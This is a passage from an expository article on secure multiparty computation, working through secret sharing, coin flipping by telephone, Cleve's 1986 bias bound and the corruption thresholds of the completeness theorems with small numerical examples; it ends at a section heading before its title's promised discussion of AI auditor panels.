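# Corruption thresholds and the limits of fairness in secure multiparty computation, and what they imply for panels of AI auditors

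## Computing together without a trusted party: the first protocols, 1979 to 1985

Secure multiparty computation is the branch of cryptography that deals with joint calculations among people or organisations who do not trust one another. Each participant, or party, holds a private input, and the parties want to compute an agreed function of all the inputs without showing their own to one another. The first protocols (step-by-step rules for who sends what to whom) appeared from 1979 onwards, for small tasks such as guarding a key or tossing a coin.

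Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, want to know how many serious incidents they had between them last year. A had 12, B had 7 and C had 23, but none of them will disclose its own figure. They can compute the total by additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking shares that add up to it. They do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. (Any modulus larger than the largest possible total would do.) A draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 55 and 80, as its first two shares. Its third share must then be 79, because 55 + 80 + 79 = 214, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. A keeps the first share and sends the second to B and the third to C. B and C split their counts in the same way.

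| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 12 | 55 | 80 | 79 |
| B's count, 7 | 31 | 90 | 88 |
| C's count, 23 | 64 | 17 | 43 |
| Column sum, modulo 101 | 49 | 86 | 8 |

Each laboratory adds up its own column and announces the result. The announced results add up to 49 + 86 + 8 = 143, and subtracting 101 leaves 42, the true total. This works because adding down the columns first gives the same total as adding across the rows first. *Private Location Sharing for Decentralized Routing services* (2022) gives the same method for any number of parties.

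B has learned very little about A. It has seen only 80, a number A drew at random, and later a column sum that includes the other laboratories' shares. Pooling notes doesn't help much either. Together, A and B hold two of C's three shares, 64 and 17, but the third could be anything from 0 to 100, and so could C's count. According to *Fair and Differentially Private Distributed Frequency Estimation* (2021), this kind of aggregation stays secure even if all but one of the computing parties pool what they see, provided they follow the rules.

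Once A and B have the total, they can subtract their own counts and find that C had 23 incidents. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the leak is in the answer they all agreed to compute. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) reports that the designers of a study of the gender pay gap in Boston knew of the problem and recommended at least five contributors, which is more than the three laboratories here. Companies have pooled real security data by related methods. MIT News described a platform called SCRAM, which computes on encrypted data from firms. Each contributing firm then uses its own key to help decrypt only the answer.

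So far the laboratories have all followed the protocol. If C announces last, it hears 49 and 86 first and knows the total before anyone else does. It can then stay silent, and A and B never learn the total. Or it can announce 98 instead of 8, and A and B will compute a total of 31 with no reason to doubt it. C could also have produced 31 much more simply, by entering a false count of 12 at the start instead of 23.

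### The ideal trusted party and four guarantees

Cryptographers treat those two ways of reaching 31 differently. If an incorruptible helper took each laboratory's count in private, added them up and gave everyone the total, C could lie to the helper about its count, but it could not change the sum after hearing it or keep A and B from receiving it. Under the standard definition, a protocol is secure if an attack on it can do no more harm than the same parties could do with this helper, known as an ideal trusted party. The protocol is therefore at fault if it allows the false announcement, but not if it allows the false input. Cohen and Lindell (2016), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, note that no protocol can prevent a party from refusing to take part or quitting before the end, either. A protocol can at most limit what a party gains by quitting.

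To prove that a protocol meets the definition, one shows that the cheats could have made up everything they saw. If A and B collude against C but follow the rules, they receive 64, 17 and the announcement 8 from C. The first two numbers are random, so A and B could have drawn them themselves. The third is the number that brings their own column sums, 49 and 86, to the total of 42, so they could have calculated it from the total. They therefore learn nothing from C's messages that the helper's answer would not have given them.

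Parties who cheat are called corrupted. As a worst case, the theory assumes that a single adversary controls them all, so they share everything they know and act together. A semi-honest corrupted party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious one may do anything, including lie, stay silent or send different messages to different people. The laboratories' protocol withstands two semi-honest parties out of three, but a single malicious one breaks it. A claim of security must therefore specify both the type of adversary and the corruption threshold, which is the largest number t of the n parties that can be corrupted while a stated guarantee still holds. If fewer than half are corrupted, there is an honest majority.

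Four guarantees matter here. Privacy means that the corrupted parties learn only their own inputs and outputs and what follows from them. Correctness means that an honest party never accepts a wrong output. C's announcement of 98 broke correctness but not privacy. Fairness means that if the corrupted parties learn the output, the honest ones do too. In this field, the term does not refer to fairness between social groups. Guaranteed output delivery is a stronger guarantee, under which the honest parties obtain the output whatever the corrupted ones do.

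Fairness and guaranteed output are easy to confuse, but Cohen and Lindell show how a protocol can have the first without the second. They take any protocol that guarantees output and add a first step in which every party must send "OK" over a broadcast channel, which ensures that all parties receive the same message. If anyone fails to send it, everybody stops. One party can therefore halt the computation, but only before anyone has learned anything, so the protocol is fair but does not guarantee output. With only two parties the distinction disappears, because if one quits, the honest party can substitute a default value for the missing input and compute the function alone. This is dangerous in a larger group because the honest parties may not know who is cheating, and replacing an honest member's input could be disastrous, for instance in an election.

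Security with abort gives up both fairness and guaranteed output delivery. It preserves privacy and correctness, but the corrupted parties may see the output first and then deny it to the others by aborting, that is, by no longer sending valid messages. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (2009), describe this guarantee using a weakened trusted party that gives the adversary its output, waits for "continue" or "abort", and only then delivers either the result or a blank to the honest party. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK* that most protocols offer only security with abort, and that an adversary can trigger aborts repeatedly, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack.

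### Shamir's secret sharing

Additive sharing requires every share to recover the secret, so one lost or withheld share makes recovery impossible. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) removed this restriction. It starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

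Shamir replaced the padlocks with a polynomial. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a quadratic curve, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. To split a secret among n people so that any k can recover it, the owner picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives person i the polynomial's value at i. As before, the arithmetic is modulo a prime.

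Take the secret 42, five holders, and a requirement of three, again modulo 101. The owner draws two random coefficients, say 10 and 7, which makes the polynomial

q(x) = 42 + 10x + 7x².

The five shares are q(1) = 59, q(2) = 90, q(3) = 34, q(4) = 93 and q(5) = 65. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret because the value of any quadratic at zero equals 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). Here that is 177 − 270 + 34 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. Any other group of three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

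Holders 1 and 2 learn nothing about the secret from their shares alone. If they guess that the secret is 0, the polynomial 73x + 87x² fits, because it equals 0 at x = 0 and gives their shares, 59 and 90. For every other guess from 1 to 100 there is likewise exactly one polynomial that fits, and all of these polynomials were equally likely when the owner drew the coefficients. Their shares therefore don't favour any value over another, and no amount of computing power changes this.

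The price of secrecy is availability. If recovery takes k of n shares, k − 1 colluders learn nothing, but once n − k + 1 shares are missing only k − 1 remain, and the secret is gone. Raising k by one protects against one more spy and against one fewer saboteur. For five holders the choices are these:

| Shares needed (k) | Colluders who still learn nothing | Missing shares that block recovery |
|---|---|---|
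| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the scheme must keep the secret from t corrupted holders and still let the others recover it without them. Secrecy requires k ≥ t + 1, and recovery requires n − t ≥ k. Together these give n ≥ 2t + 1, so the corrupted holders must be a minority. Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1 for this reason. With five holders, this gives k = 3, the middle row of the table. The same threshold of one half recurs throughout the rest of the subject.

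Shamir also saw the scheme as a way to distribute authority. In his example, a company requires three executives to sign a cheque, so an unfaithful executive needs two accomplices to forge one. The president could hold three shares, enough to sign alone, and each vice-president two. He wrote that a suitable choice of k and n lets any sufficiently large majority take an action and any sufficiently large minority block it. When people hold unequal numbers of shares, the threshold applies to the number of shares an adversary controls rather than the number of people.

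Shamir's shares can be added like the additive ones, so the three laboratories could have used a two-of-three version. If C then fell silent after distributing its shares, A and B could finish without it. A and B could also read C's count directly, but they could already get it by subtracting their own counts from the total, so the sturdier scheme gives up very little privacy for this task with three parties. It still doesn't protect against lies. If holder 3 in the example above hands in 35 instead of 34, the three holders recover 43, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

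### Cards and coins by telephone

Secret sharing protects an existing secret, while other early protocols had to generate a random outcome between two people who would both like to influence it. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) considered whether two players can deal a fair hand over the telephone, with no cards and no dealer. They gave both a proof that this is impossible and a working method for doing it.

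The proof uses a deck of three cards, X, Y and Z, and deals one to each player. After the deal, Bob can in principle list every card that Alice might hold given the messages she sent. The list must have exactly two cards, because one would reveal her hand and three would include the card he holds. The same is true of Alice's list for Bob. Two such lists always share a card, so the same messages could have dealt that card to both players, which a valid deal must rule out. The method avoids this by using encryption whose layers can be removed in any order, so that each player can lock and unlock cards without seeing the other's. The proof and the method are compatible because the proof gives Bob unlimited time to search through every possibility, while the method relies on his being unable to. Impossibility results in this field always depend on the model they assume.

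*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) considers the simplest random outcome, a coin toss. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Neither will accept a toss that the other reports. Blum's solution depends on a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. Alice puts a bit inside, Bob cannot read it, and Alice cannot change it afterwards. *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2010) presents the protocol in the following form.

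1. Alice picks a random bit a, 0 or 1, and sends Bob a commitment to it.
2. Bob picks a random bit b and sends it to Alice openly.
3. Alice opens the commitment and so reveals a.
4. Both output a XOR b, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

Blum's envelope relies on the difficulty of factoring. Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product. Blum asked for primes of 80 digits, but this example uses 3 and 7, whose product is 21. Alice picks a number, say 2, and sends Bob only its square, 4. Modulo 21, the four numbers whose square is 4 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute, is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16, and this sign is Alice's hidden bit. Bob knows the primes and can find all four roots, but he cannot tell which one she picked, so his guess at the sign is a fair toss. Alice cannot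 switch from 2 to 5 after hearing the guess, because she would have to find 5, and the difference 5 − 2 = 3 would reveal one of Bob's primes. Factoring a 160-digit product was far beyond the computers of 1981.

If both sides finish, neither can bias the result. Alice fixes a before she sees b, and Bob picks b without knowing a, so the XOR is random as long as at least one of them chooses their bit at random. But Alice learns the result as soon as b arrives, while Bob has to wait for her to open the commitment.

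Suppose Alice wants a 1. If a XOR b is 1, she opens the commitment and Bob outputs 1. If it is 0, she hangs up. Bob still needs a result, so he tosses a coin of his own, which comes up 1 half of the time. The probability that he ends with 1 is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The bias, meaning how far a cheat can push the probability from one half, is 1/4. Beimel and colleagues note that Alice can do no better in this protocol. Half of the time the bits already favour her. Otherwise she can either open, and lose for certain, or quit, which gives her an even chance. Bob cannot cheat this way, because by the time he learns the result Alice has it too.

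Changing Bob's rule of tossing his own coin when Alice disappears helps only if he knows which result she wants. Suppose he always outputs 0 instead. If he knows that she wants a 1, as he would in a dispute over a car, this works, because she loses by quitting and so has no reason to quit. If he does not know what she wants, the new rule is worse than the old one, because an Alice who secretly prefers 0 can now get it every time by opening when the result is 0 and quitting when it is 1.

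How much the flaw matters depends on what Bob may do when the call is cut off. If he may declare that there was no toss, Alice can prevent a result, but Bob still accepts a 1 at most half the time, and he can treat her as a cheat. This is security with abort, and Moran and colleagues grant that it is enough for some applications. It is not enough when Bob must output a bit regardless, for example because an election or a lottery needs its random number. Moran and colleagues give the case of an adversary who controls the communication channel and can cut it. If "no toss" only means that the two try again, Alice can keep hanging up until she likes the answer. With three attempts she gets her 1 with probability 7/8. Declaring no toss is therefore harmless only if they don't try again, or if Alice is penalized for quitting.

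Blum noted in a footnote that a party might quit if it disliked the result. His remedy was to have the parties sign their messages, so that if one stopped halfway, the other could take the signed record to a judge, who would enforce completion. This is a sensible answer for a divorced couple, but it brings back a trusted third party. The role is less demanding, since the judge acts only if there is a dispute and follows a procedure so mechanical that Blum suggested thinking of the judge as a computer.

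A year later, Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) generalized these separate puzzles into one problem, in which m people each hold a private number and want to compute a function of all the numbers without revealing them. In his best-known example, two millionaires want to learn which of them is richer and nothing else. Yao also listed things that could not be done. In his model, whenever two people exchange secrets of a certain kind, one of them can use a version of Alice's coin trick to get the other's secret while keeping their own, with probability at least one half.

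With three people, falling silent may not disrupt a joint coin toss. In a scheme that Yao sketched, A sends a random bit to B, B sends one to C, C sends one to A, and the result is the XOR of all three. Two people know each bit, so if any one person falls silent, the other two can still compute the result. But if A tells C the first bit, C knows both earlier bits before choosing the last, and the pair can dictate the outcome. In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that no protocol can remove the bias altogether once half of the parties may be corrupted.

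## 1986: Cleve's proof that half the parties can bias any coin toss

By 1985, cryptographers had designed coin-tossing protocols for groups that stay almost perfectly fair as long as fewer than half of the members are corrupted. Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no protocol can stay this fair when half or more are corrupted. Most of the proof deals with two parties, one of whom may be corrupted, and the result for larger groups follows from that case in a few lines.

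Suppose Alice and Bob exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit. In every round Alice sends a message and Bob replies. When both are honest, their bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, where ε is some number above zero. Cleve's theorem is that at least one of the two can then cheat, using only ordinary computing power, and bias the other's bit by at least

ε / (4r + 1).

If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1/(8r + 2). With 10 rounds that is 1/82, enough to raise the probability of one result from 50% to about 51.2%. With 100 rounds it is 1/802, which gives about 50.12%. The theorem doesn't specify which party can cheat or which result they can favour.

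Cleve's proof shows that one party can cheat if talking makes the two agree even slightly more than half of the time. Two people who toss separate coins and never talk agree exactly half of the time, so ε is zero and neither can bias the other. If they agree three times in four after ten rounds, the guaranteed bias is 1/164.

Cleve accepted that a small bias is good enough for many applications, but cryptographers usually want a much stronger guarantee than a bias of 1/802. A slightly longer key can make a code many times harder to break, so they expect the chance of a successful attack to shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length. Cleve's bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Getting it down to one in a million takes about 125,000 rounds, and a protocol of that length might still have a larger bias, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

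### Default outputs and the 4r + 1 cheats

Bob may quit at any time, and Alice must still output a bit, so at every stage she has a default output, the bit she would announce if she heard nothing more from him. Her default if Bob quits at round i is aᵢ, and her output if he stays to the end is aᵣ₊₁. She can compute aᵢ before she sends her message in round i, because it depends only on her random choices and what Bob sent in earlier rounds.

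Bob has defaults too. He outputs the bit bᵢ if Alice quits right after sending her message in round i, so b₀ is his output if she sends nothing, and bᵣ is his output if she finishes. He can compute bᵢ as soon as her round i message arrives.

Before the first message, a₁ and b₀ are independent. By the end, the defaults are the real outputs, aᵣ₊₁ and bᵣ, which agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so the messages must have made the defaults more likely to agree. Each message changes only the recipient's default. When Alice is about to send a message that would move Bob's default towards hers, she already knows her own and can decide whether to send it.

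Suppose Alice wants Bob to output 0 and attacks in round i. She follows the protocol until then and computes aᵢ. If aᵢ is 0, she sends her message for that round and then quits, which leaves Bob with bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, she quits without sending the message, which leaves him with the older default, bᵢ₋₁. She can do the reverse if she wants a 1, and Bob has the same two options against her. That makes four attacks for each round, or 4r in all. Cleve added one more, in which Alice quits before sending anything, to handle protocols where b₀ is already biased.

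A one-round protocol is small enough to check by hand. Alice sends a random bit x, Bob replies with a random bit y, and both output x XOR y. If either disappears, the other tosses a coin of their own. With r = 1 there are five cheats:

| Cheat | What the cheat does | What the other party outputs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice quits at once | Sends nothing | Bob's own coin | 0 |
| Alice wants 0 | Sends x if her own coin shows 0, otherwise quits | A random bit either way | 0 |
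| Alice wants 1 | Sends x if her own coin shows 1, otherwise quits | A random bit either way | 0 |
| Bob wants 0 | Replies if x XOR y is 0, otherwise quits | 0 with probability 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob wants 1 | Replies if x XOR y is 1, otherwise quits | 1 with probability 3/4 | 1/4 |

The biases add up to 1/2, and their average is 1/10, which is exactly 1/(8r + 2) for r = 1. Bob could bias the coin more by choosing y after he sees x, but the proof needs only cheaters who quit. Changing the defaults doesn't lower the total. If Alice always outputs 0 when Bob disappears, his two biases become 1/2 and 0, and the total is still 1/2.

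In general, the bias that Alice achieves at round i is

- Pr[aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 0] + Pr[aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ₋₁ = 0] − 1/2 if she wants a 0,
- Pr[aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1] + Pr[aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ₋₁ = 1] − 1/2 if she wants a 1.

The first terms of the two lines add up to the probability that aᵢ equals bᵢ, and the second terms to the probability that aᵢ differs from bᵢ₋₁. The sum of the two biases is therefore

Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁],

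which is exactly how much Alice's message raises the agreement between the defaults. By the same calculation, Bob's two cheats at round i add up to Pr[aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ], the rise that his reply produces.

Adding these up over all the rounds, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

Pr[aᵣ₊₁ = bᵣ] − Pr[a₁ = b₀].

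The first of these is at least 1/2 + ε. To bound the second, let p be the probability of b₀'s more likely value. Since a₁ is independent of b₀, the two match with probability at most p. The 4r cheats therefore have a total bias of at least 1/2 + ε − p. The remaining cheat, who quits at once and leaves Bob with b₀, has a bias of p − 1/2. The biases of all 4r + 1 cheats sum to at least ε, so at least one cheat has a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1).

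The calculation also explains why more rounds help. A protocol has to raise the agreement somewhere, but it can spread the rise over many messages so that withholding any one of them gains its sender little. In Blum's telephone toss the whole rise comes when Alice opens her commitment, so she can gain 1/4 by hanging up at that point. Cleve also gave a protocol that spreads the rise more thinly, with a bias of order 1/√r, which is still well above his lower bound. He left the gap as an open problem.

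The averaging argument doesn't identify which cheat works, but an attacker can find out by simulation. A coin toss has no secret inputs, so she can run both sides herself many times, try every cheat and keep the best. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) shows that an even simpler attack is enough. Cleve's cheat chooses between quitting now and quitting one round later. The paper splits this cheat into two attackers. One quits now if the default is unfavourable, the other quits one round later if the default is favourable, and each otherwise plays honestly to the end. An honest finish gives a fair bit, so the average bias of the two attackers is half that of the original cheat. At least one of them therefore achieves a bias of ε/(8r + 2), or 1/164 for ten rounds with perfect agreement. This attacker breaks the rules at one fixed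 point or not at all, which would be hard to distinguish from an unreliable connection.

### Larger groups

Suppose four laboratories had a coin-tossing protocol that no two of them could bias. Alice could run the first two laboratories' programs on her computer, and Bob could run the other two on his, with the two computers exchanging any messages between the pairs. Alice and Bob would then have a two-party toss that neither could bias, which is impossible. So at least one of the two pairs can bias the four-party protocol, by doing whatever Alice or Bob would do.

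Cleve extended the same argument to n parties by dividing them into two groups, as equal in size as possible, and letting one player simulate each group. If the parties communicate over c channels, the simulated conversation takes at most r × n × c rounds, so the bias is at least ε/(4rnc + 1). For four laboratories that always agree, use ten rounds and share a single broadcast channel, the bound is 1/322. This is lower than for two parties because the simulation may need many more rounds, but it is still far too large to be negligible.

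An odd number of parties splits into unequal groups. With three parties, the groups are a pair and a single member, and under the theorem either could be the one able to cheat. But some protocols withstand any one corrupted party out of three, so in those protocols the pair must be able to cheat. A coalition of half the parties, rounded up, is always large enough to cheat. Since the earlier protocols are safe against any smaller coalition, the corruption threshold for a coin toss with negligible bias is the largest whole number below n/2, which is one party out of three or four and two out of five or six.

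The proof shows that some coalitions of half the parties can cheat, but not that all of them can. Four laboratories can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and in each division at least one pair can bias the toss. So at least three of the six possible pairs can bias it, and the other three may be harmless. Someone who knew which laboratories might collude could perhaps design a protocol around them, but no protocol can withstand every possible pair.

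The colluders need only be able to quit, to run the programs that honest parties would run, and to talk to one another in private so that they can pool what they know and stop together. The attack works even if the honest parties have private lines that the colluders can't read, or a broadcast channel. Cleve left open how much bias the colluders could cause without a private channel of their own.

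Better encryption doesn't help either. Moran and colleagues point out that the bound holds under any computational assumption, because the cheat only has to simulate an honest party and look at its output before deciding whether to quit. Even with perfectly secure commitments, Alice can compute her default output, because the protocol requires her to have one ready in case Bob disappears. In this respect the theorem is stronger than the impossibility proof for mental poker, which assumes unlimited computing time.

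### What the theorem assumes

Cleve's proof requires the honest party to output a bit whatever happens. Beimel, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales*, stress that honest parties are not allowed to stop even when they catch somebody cheating. If they can declare that there was no toss, their default outputs are no longer always bits and the proof fails. Blum's protocol is then good enough, as long as the parties don't toss again after a failed toss.

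The theorem also assumes that the parties have no trusted helper and that they take turns sending messages, so one of them always hears from the other first. If a trusted source announced a random bit to both parties, their defaults could agree perfectly before they exchanged any messages, leaving no rise in agreement for a cheat to exploit. A channel that forced both parties to send at exactly the same moment would also help. Each could send a random bit, and both could output the XOR, counting a missing bit as 0. Neither would gain by quitting, because each would have to decide before seeing the other's bit.

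The model includes no penalty for quitting. The theorem addresses how far a cheater can shift the probabilities, but not whether cheating is profitable. For a party that stands to win $1,000 on a ten-round toss, a bias of 1/82 is worth about $12 on average. If quitting meant losing a large enough deposit, cheating would still be possible but would lose money. How large the deposit must be depends on what the parties stand to gain, including from outside the protocol.

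The least obvious assumption is that a cheat has time to compute the default output before the next message is due. This is always true in Cleve's model, because the honest party can compute its defaults efficiently and there is no clock. Real protocols can have deadlines. If computing the default takes an hour and the message is due in a minute, the cheat has to decide whether to quit without knowing the default. In *Good things come to those who wait*, Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues proved that a protocol can beat Cleve's bound against attackers with limited time only if it contains a feasible computation that even many computers working in parallel cannot finish in time. Otherwise the attacker could compute every default before the deadline and carry out Cleve's attack.

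These are all assumptions about the setting, so a designer may be able to change them. The requirement that the parties agree more often than chance is different, because a coin toss is of little use if the parties cannot agree on the result, even though dropping the requirement makes the problem easy.

### Why XOR cannot be fair

The theorem also rules out fair protocols for some functions of private inputs. Suppose Alice and Bob had a fair protocol for XOR, in which each enters a bit and both learn whether the bits differ. They could use it to toss a coin by entering random bits. Bob could not bias the result through his input, because he would have to choose it without knowing Alice's bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. He also could not gain by quitting after learning the result, because fairness guarantees that Alice would learn it too. If he quit before learning it, Alice could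 replace his input with 0 and output her own random bit.

Alice's output would be unbiased whatever Bob did, and by the same argument Bob's would be unbiased whatever Alice did. This contradicts Cleve's theorem, so no fair protocol for XOR exists. A protocol for XOR can still offer security with abort, but a cheat can bias a coin toss built on it in the same way that a cheat can bias Blum's.

The argument depends on the fact that one random input is enough to make the result of XOR random. This isn't true of AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If Bob enters 0, the result is 0 whatever Alice enters, even when a trusted party does the calculation. A fair protocol for AND therefore doesn't give a fair coin in this way, and Cleve's theorem leaves open whether such a protocol exists. In *Full Characterization of Functions that Imply Fair Coin Tossing*, Asharov, Lindell and Rabin (2013)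 later worked out exactly which functions with finitely many possible inputs and a one-bit output do yield a fair coin.

According to Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), most cryptographers concluded from Cleve's proof about coin tossing that nothing of interest could be computed fairly without an honest majority, and for two decades they treated the question as closed. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* disproved this by constructing fair two-party protocols for several functions, including AND.

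## 1987 to 2006: what can be guaranteed at each number of corrupted parties

Cleve's theorem rules out a fair coin toss once half of the parties may be corrupted. Within three years of his proof, several groups showed that the parties can compute any function as well as an ideal trusted party could, provided that the corrupted parties are a small enough minority. Cryptographers call these results completeness theorems because one general method covers every function.

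The first came from *How to Play any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987), whose protocols withstand any number of semi-honest parties or any minority of malicious ones. They assume that the adversary has limited computing time and that trapdoor functions exist, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) and *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, 1988) independently removed both assumptions. Their protocols need only a private line between each pair of parties, but the thresholds are lower, at fewer than n/2 semi-honest parties or fewer than n/3 malicious ones. *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) and *Multiparty Protocols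 Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* (Beaver, 1990) then raised the malicious threshold to any minority by adding a broadcast channel and accepting a tiny chance of error.

### Adding and multiplying shares

Each party splits its input into shares and hands them out. The parties then calculate on the shares, one operation at a time, and after each step they hold shares of an intermediate result that nobody has seen. At the end they pool their shares of the final result. Addition and multiplication are enough for any function that a computer can calculate, because circuits of AND and NOT gates can calculate any such function. If 0 means false and 1 means true, then x AND y is the product xy, and NOT x is 1 − x.

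Addition needs no messages, since each party adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder. Suppose three laboratories want to keep their secrets from any one member of the group, so t = 1. They share the secrets 6 and 7 using Shamir's scheme with straight lines modulo 101, and the lines are 6 + 10x and 7 + 20x.

| | A (x = 1) | B (x = 2) | C (x = 3) | Value at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 6 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 6 |
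| Shares of 7 | 27 | 47 | 67 | 7 |
| Products of the shares, modulo 101 | 28 | 10 | 89 | 42 |

The products lie on the curve (6 + 10x)(7 + 20x), whose value at zero is 42, the product of the two secrets. The curve is quadratic, so three points are needed to determine it. Together the three laboratories can compute 3 × 28 − 3 × 10 + 89 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101. Two laboratories could not recover the product, although two were enough to recover each original secret.

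The same thing happens with any number of parties. To hide the secrets from t colluders, the polynomials must have degree t. Multiplying two of them gives a polynomial of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine, so the number of parties n must be greater than 2t.

A further multiplication would raise the degree again, beyond what three laboratories can handle. The quadratic also isn't random, since it always factors into two lines, and its coefficients could leak information about the secrets. Ben-Or and colleagues fix both problems in one step. Each laboratory deals out shares of a random quadratic whose value at zero is 0, and every laboratory adds the shares it receives to its product. If the random quadratics add up to 30x + 50x², the masked curve is 42 + 18x + 48x², and the laboratories hold 7, 68 and 23. They then drop the x² term, which leaves the line 42 + 18x and the new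 shares 60, 78 and 96.

Nobody sees the coefficients during this step. B's new share is a fixed combination of the three masked products, −2 × 7 + 5 × 68 − 2 × 23 = 280, or 78 modulo 101. The laboratories can compute this weighted sum privately, much as they computed their total number of incidents, except that only B receives the answer. A and C get their new shares in the same way, with other multipliers. The new shares put the secret 42 on a fresh random line, ready for the next operation. Only multiplications need messages, so the number of rounds depends on how many multiplications must be done one after another.

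### Why cryptography helps against a semi-honest majority

If privacy must hold against unlimited computing power, no method of multiplying can remove the requirement that n > 2t. Ben-Or and colleagues give the example of two people who each hold one bit and want to know the OR, which is 1 unless both bits are 0. If Alice holds a 1, the answer is 1 whatever Bob holds, so privacy requires his side of the conversation to look the same to her for either bit. Likewise, her side must look the same to him when he holds a 1. It follows that any conversation that can take place when both hold 1 is just as likely when both hold 0, so the answer cannot be 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The argument extends to larger groups by having each of the two people play half of the parties, as in Cleve's proof.

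An adversary with limited computing time is another matter, because Bob's messages may then contain information that Alice has no hope of extracting. Goldreich and colleagues rely on oblivious transfer, in which Alice offers two messages, Bob reads one of them, and Alice does not find out which. Their version works like this when each message is a single bit:

1. Alice picks a trapdoor function f, keeps the key for reversing it, and sends f to Bob.
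2. Bob picks two random values, applies f to one of them and sends both. The position of the one that went through f is the position of the message he wants.
3. Alice reverses f on both values. From each result she computes a bit that is hard to guess without the key, and she uses the two bits to mask her two messages.
4. Bob can unmask the message he chose, because he knows what he put into f. He can't reverse f on the other value, so the other message stays hidden.

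Alice sees two random values whichever message Bob wants, so she can't tell which one he chose. Oblivious transfer lets two people multiply bits they hold separately. If Alice has x and Bob has y, Alice draws a random bit r and offers the messages r and r XOR x. Bob takes the first if y is 0 and the second if y is 1, which gives him r XOR xy. Alice keeps r, and the two bits are shares of the product.

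In a larger group, each secret bit is the XOR of n shares, one per party. The product of two secrets then splits into products of one party's share with another's, and each pair of parties can handle its own. (Goldreich and colleagues originally used a more complicated encoding, with permutations of five objects.) No polynomial is involved, so its degree doesn't limit the number of colluders, and even n − 1 of them lack one share of each secret. The semi-honest threshold therefore rises from just under half to n − 1.

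### Parties who lie or quit

The transfer protocol fails if Bob is malicious, because he can apply f to both values and then read both messages. Goldreich and colleagues therefore require every party to commit to its input and random choices at the start, and to attach a zero-knowledge proof to each message. The proof shows that the message is what an honest party would have sent, and reveals nothing else. A malicious party can then only follow the rules or stop.

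Protocols that assume an honest majority can finish even if a party quits. Before the computation begins, each party splits its input and random bits into shares for the others, so that any majority can recover the data and no minority can. If a party quits, the others reconstruct its data and compute its remaining messages themselves, so the result is the same as if it had stayed. This gives guaranteed output delivery, but a corrupted majority could combine its shares to read every input.

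Ben-Or and colleagues used error correction because they could not rely on such proofs, which assume limited computing power. Suppose four parties hold shares of the secret 42 on the line 42 + 10x, so their true shares are 52, 62, 72 and 82, but the third reports 73. The three honest points still lie on the right line, while any other line passes through at most one of them plus the false point. The honest parties can therefore find the right line by looking for the one that fits three points, and ignore the false share.

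With three parties this doesn't work. The points 52, 62 and 73 do not lie on one line, so the parties can see that somebody lied. But each pair of points gives a different line, and the three lines give the secrets 42, 92 and 40, any of which could be right.

The same count gives the general bound. Two different polynomials of degree t agree in at most t points, so a wrong polynomial can match at most t honest shares and t false ones, or 2t in all. The right polynomial matches at least n − t shares. It is certain to match more shares than any wrong one if n − t > 2t, which means n > 3t.

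Products need more parties because they are on polynomials of degree 2t, for which the same count gives n > 4t. To get back to n > 3t, Ben-Or and colleagues have each party share its own shares with the group and prove that it multiplied them correctly, so that the group corrects false values before the degree goes up.

The dealer of a secret may also cheat by handing out shares that fit no polynomial. Ben-Or and colleagues check for this with a polynomial in two variables. Each party receives one row and one column of it. Every row crosses every column, so each pair of parties has values to compare. If the values differ, the parties complain and the dealer must publish them. Once t + 1 parties have complained, at least one complaint is honest, so the group rejects the dealer and uses a default input. An honest dealer's secret stays private throughout.

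### From one third to one half

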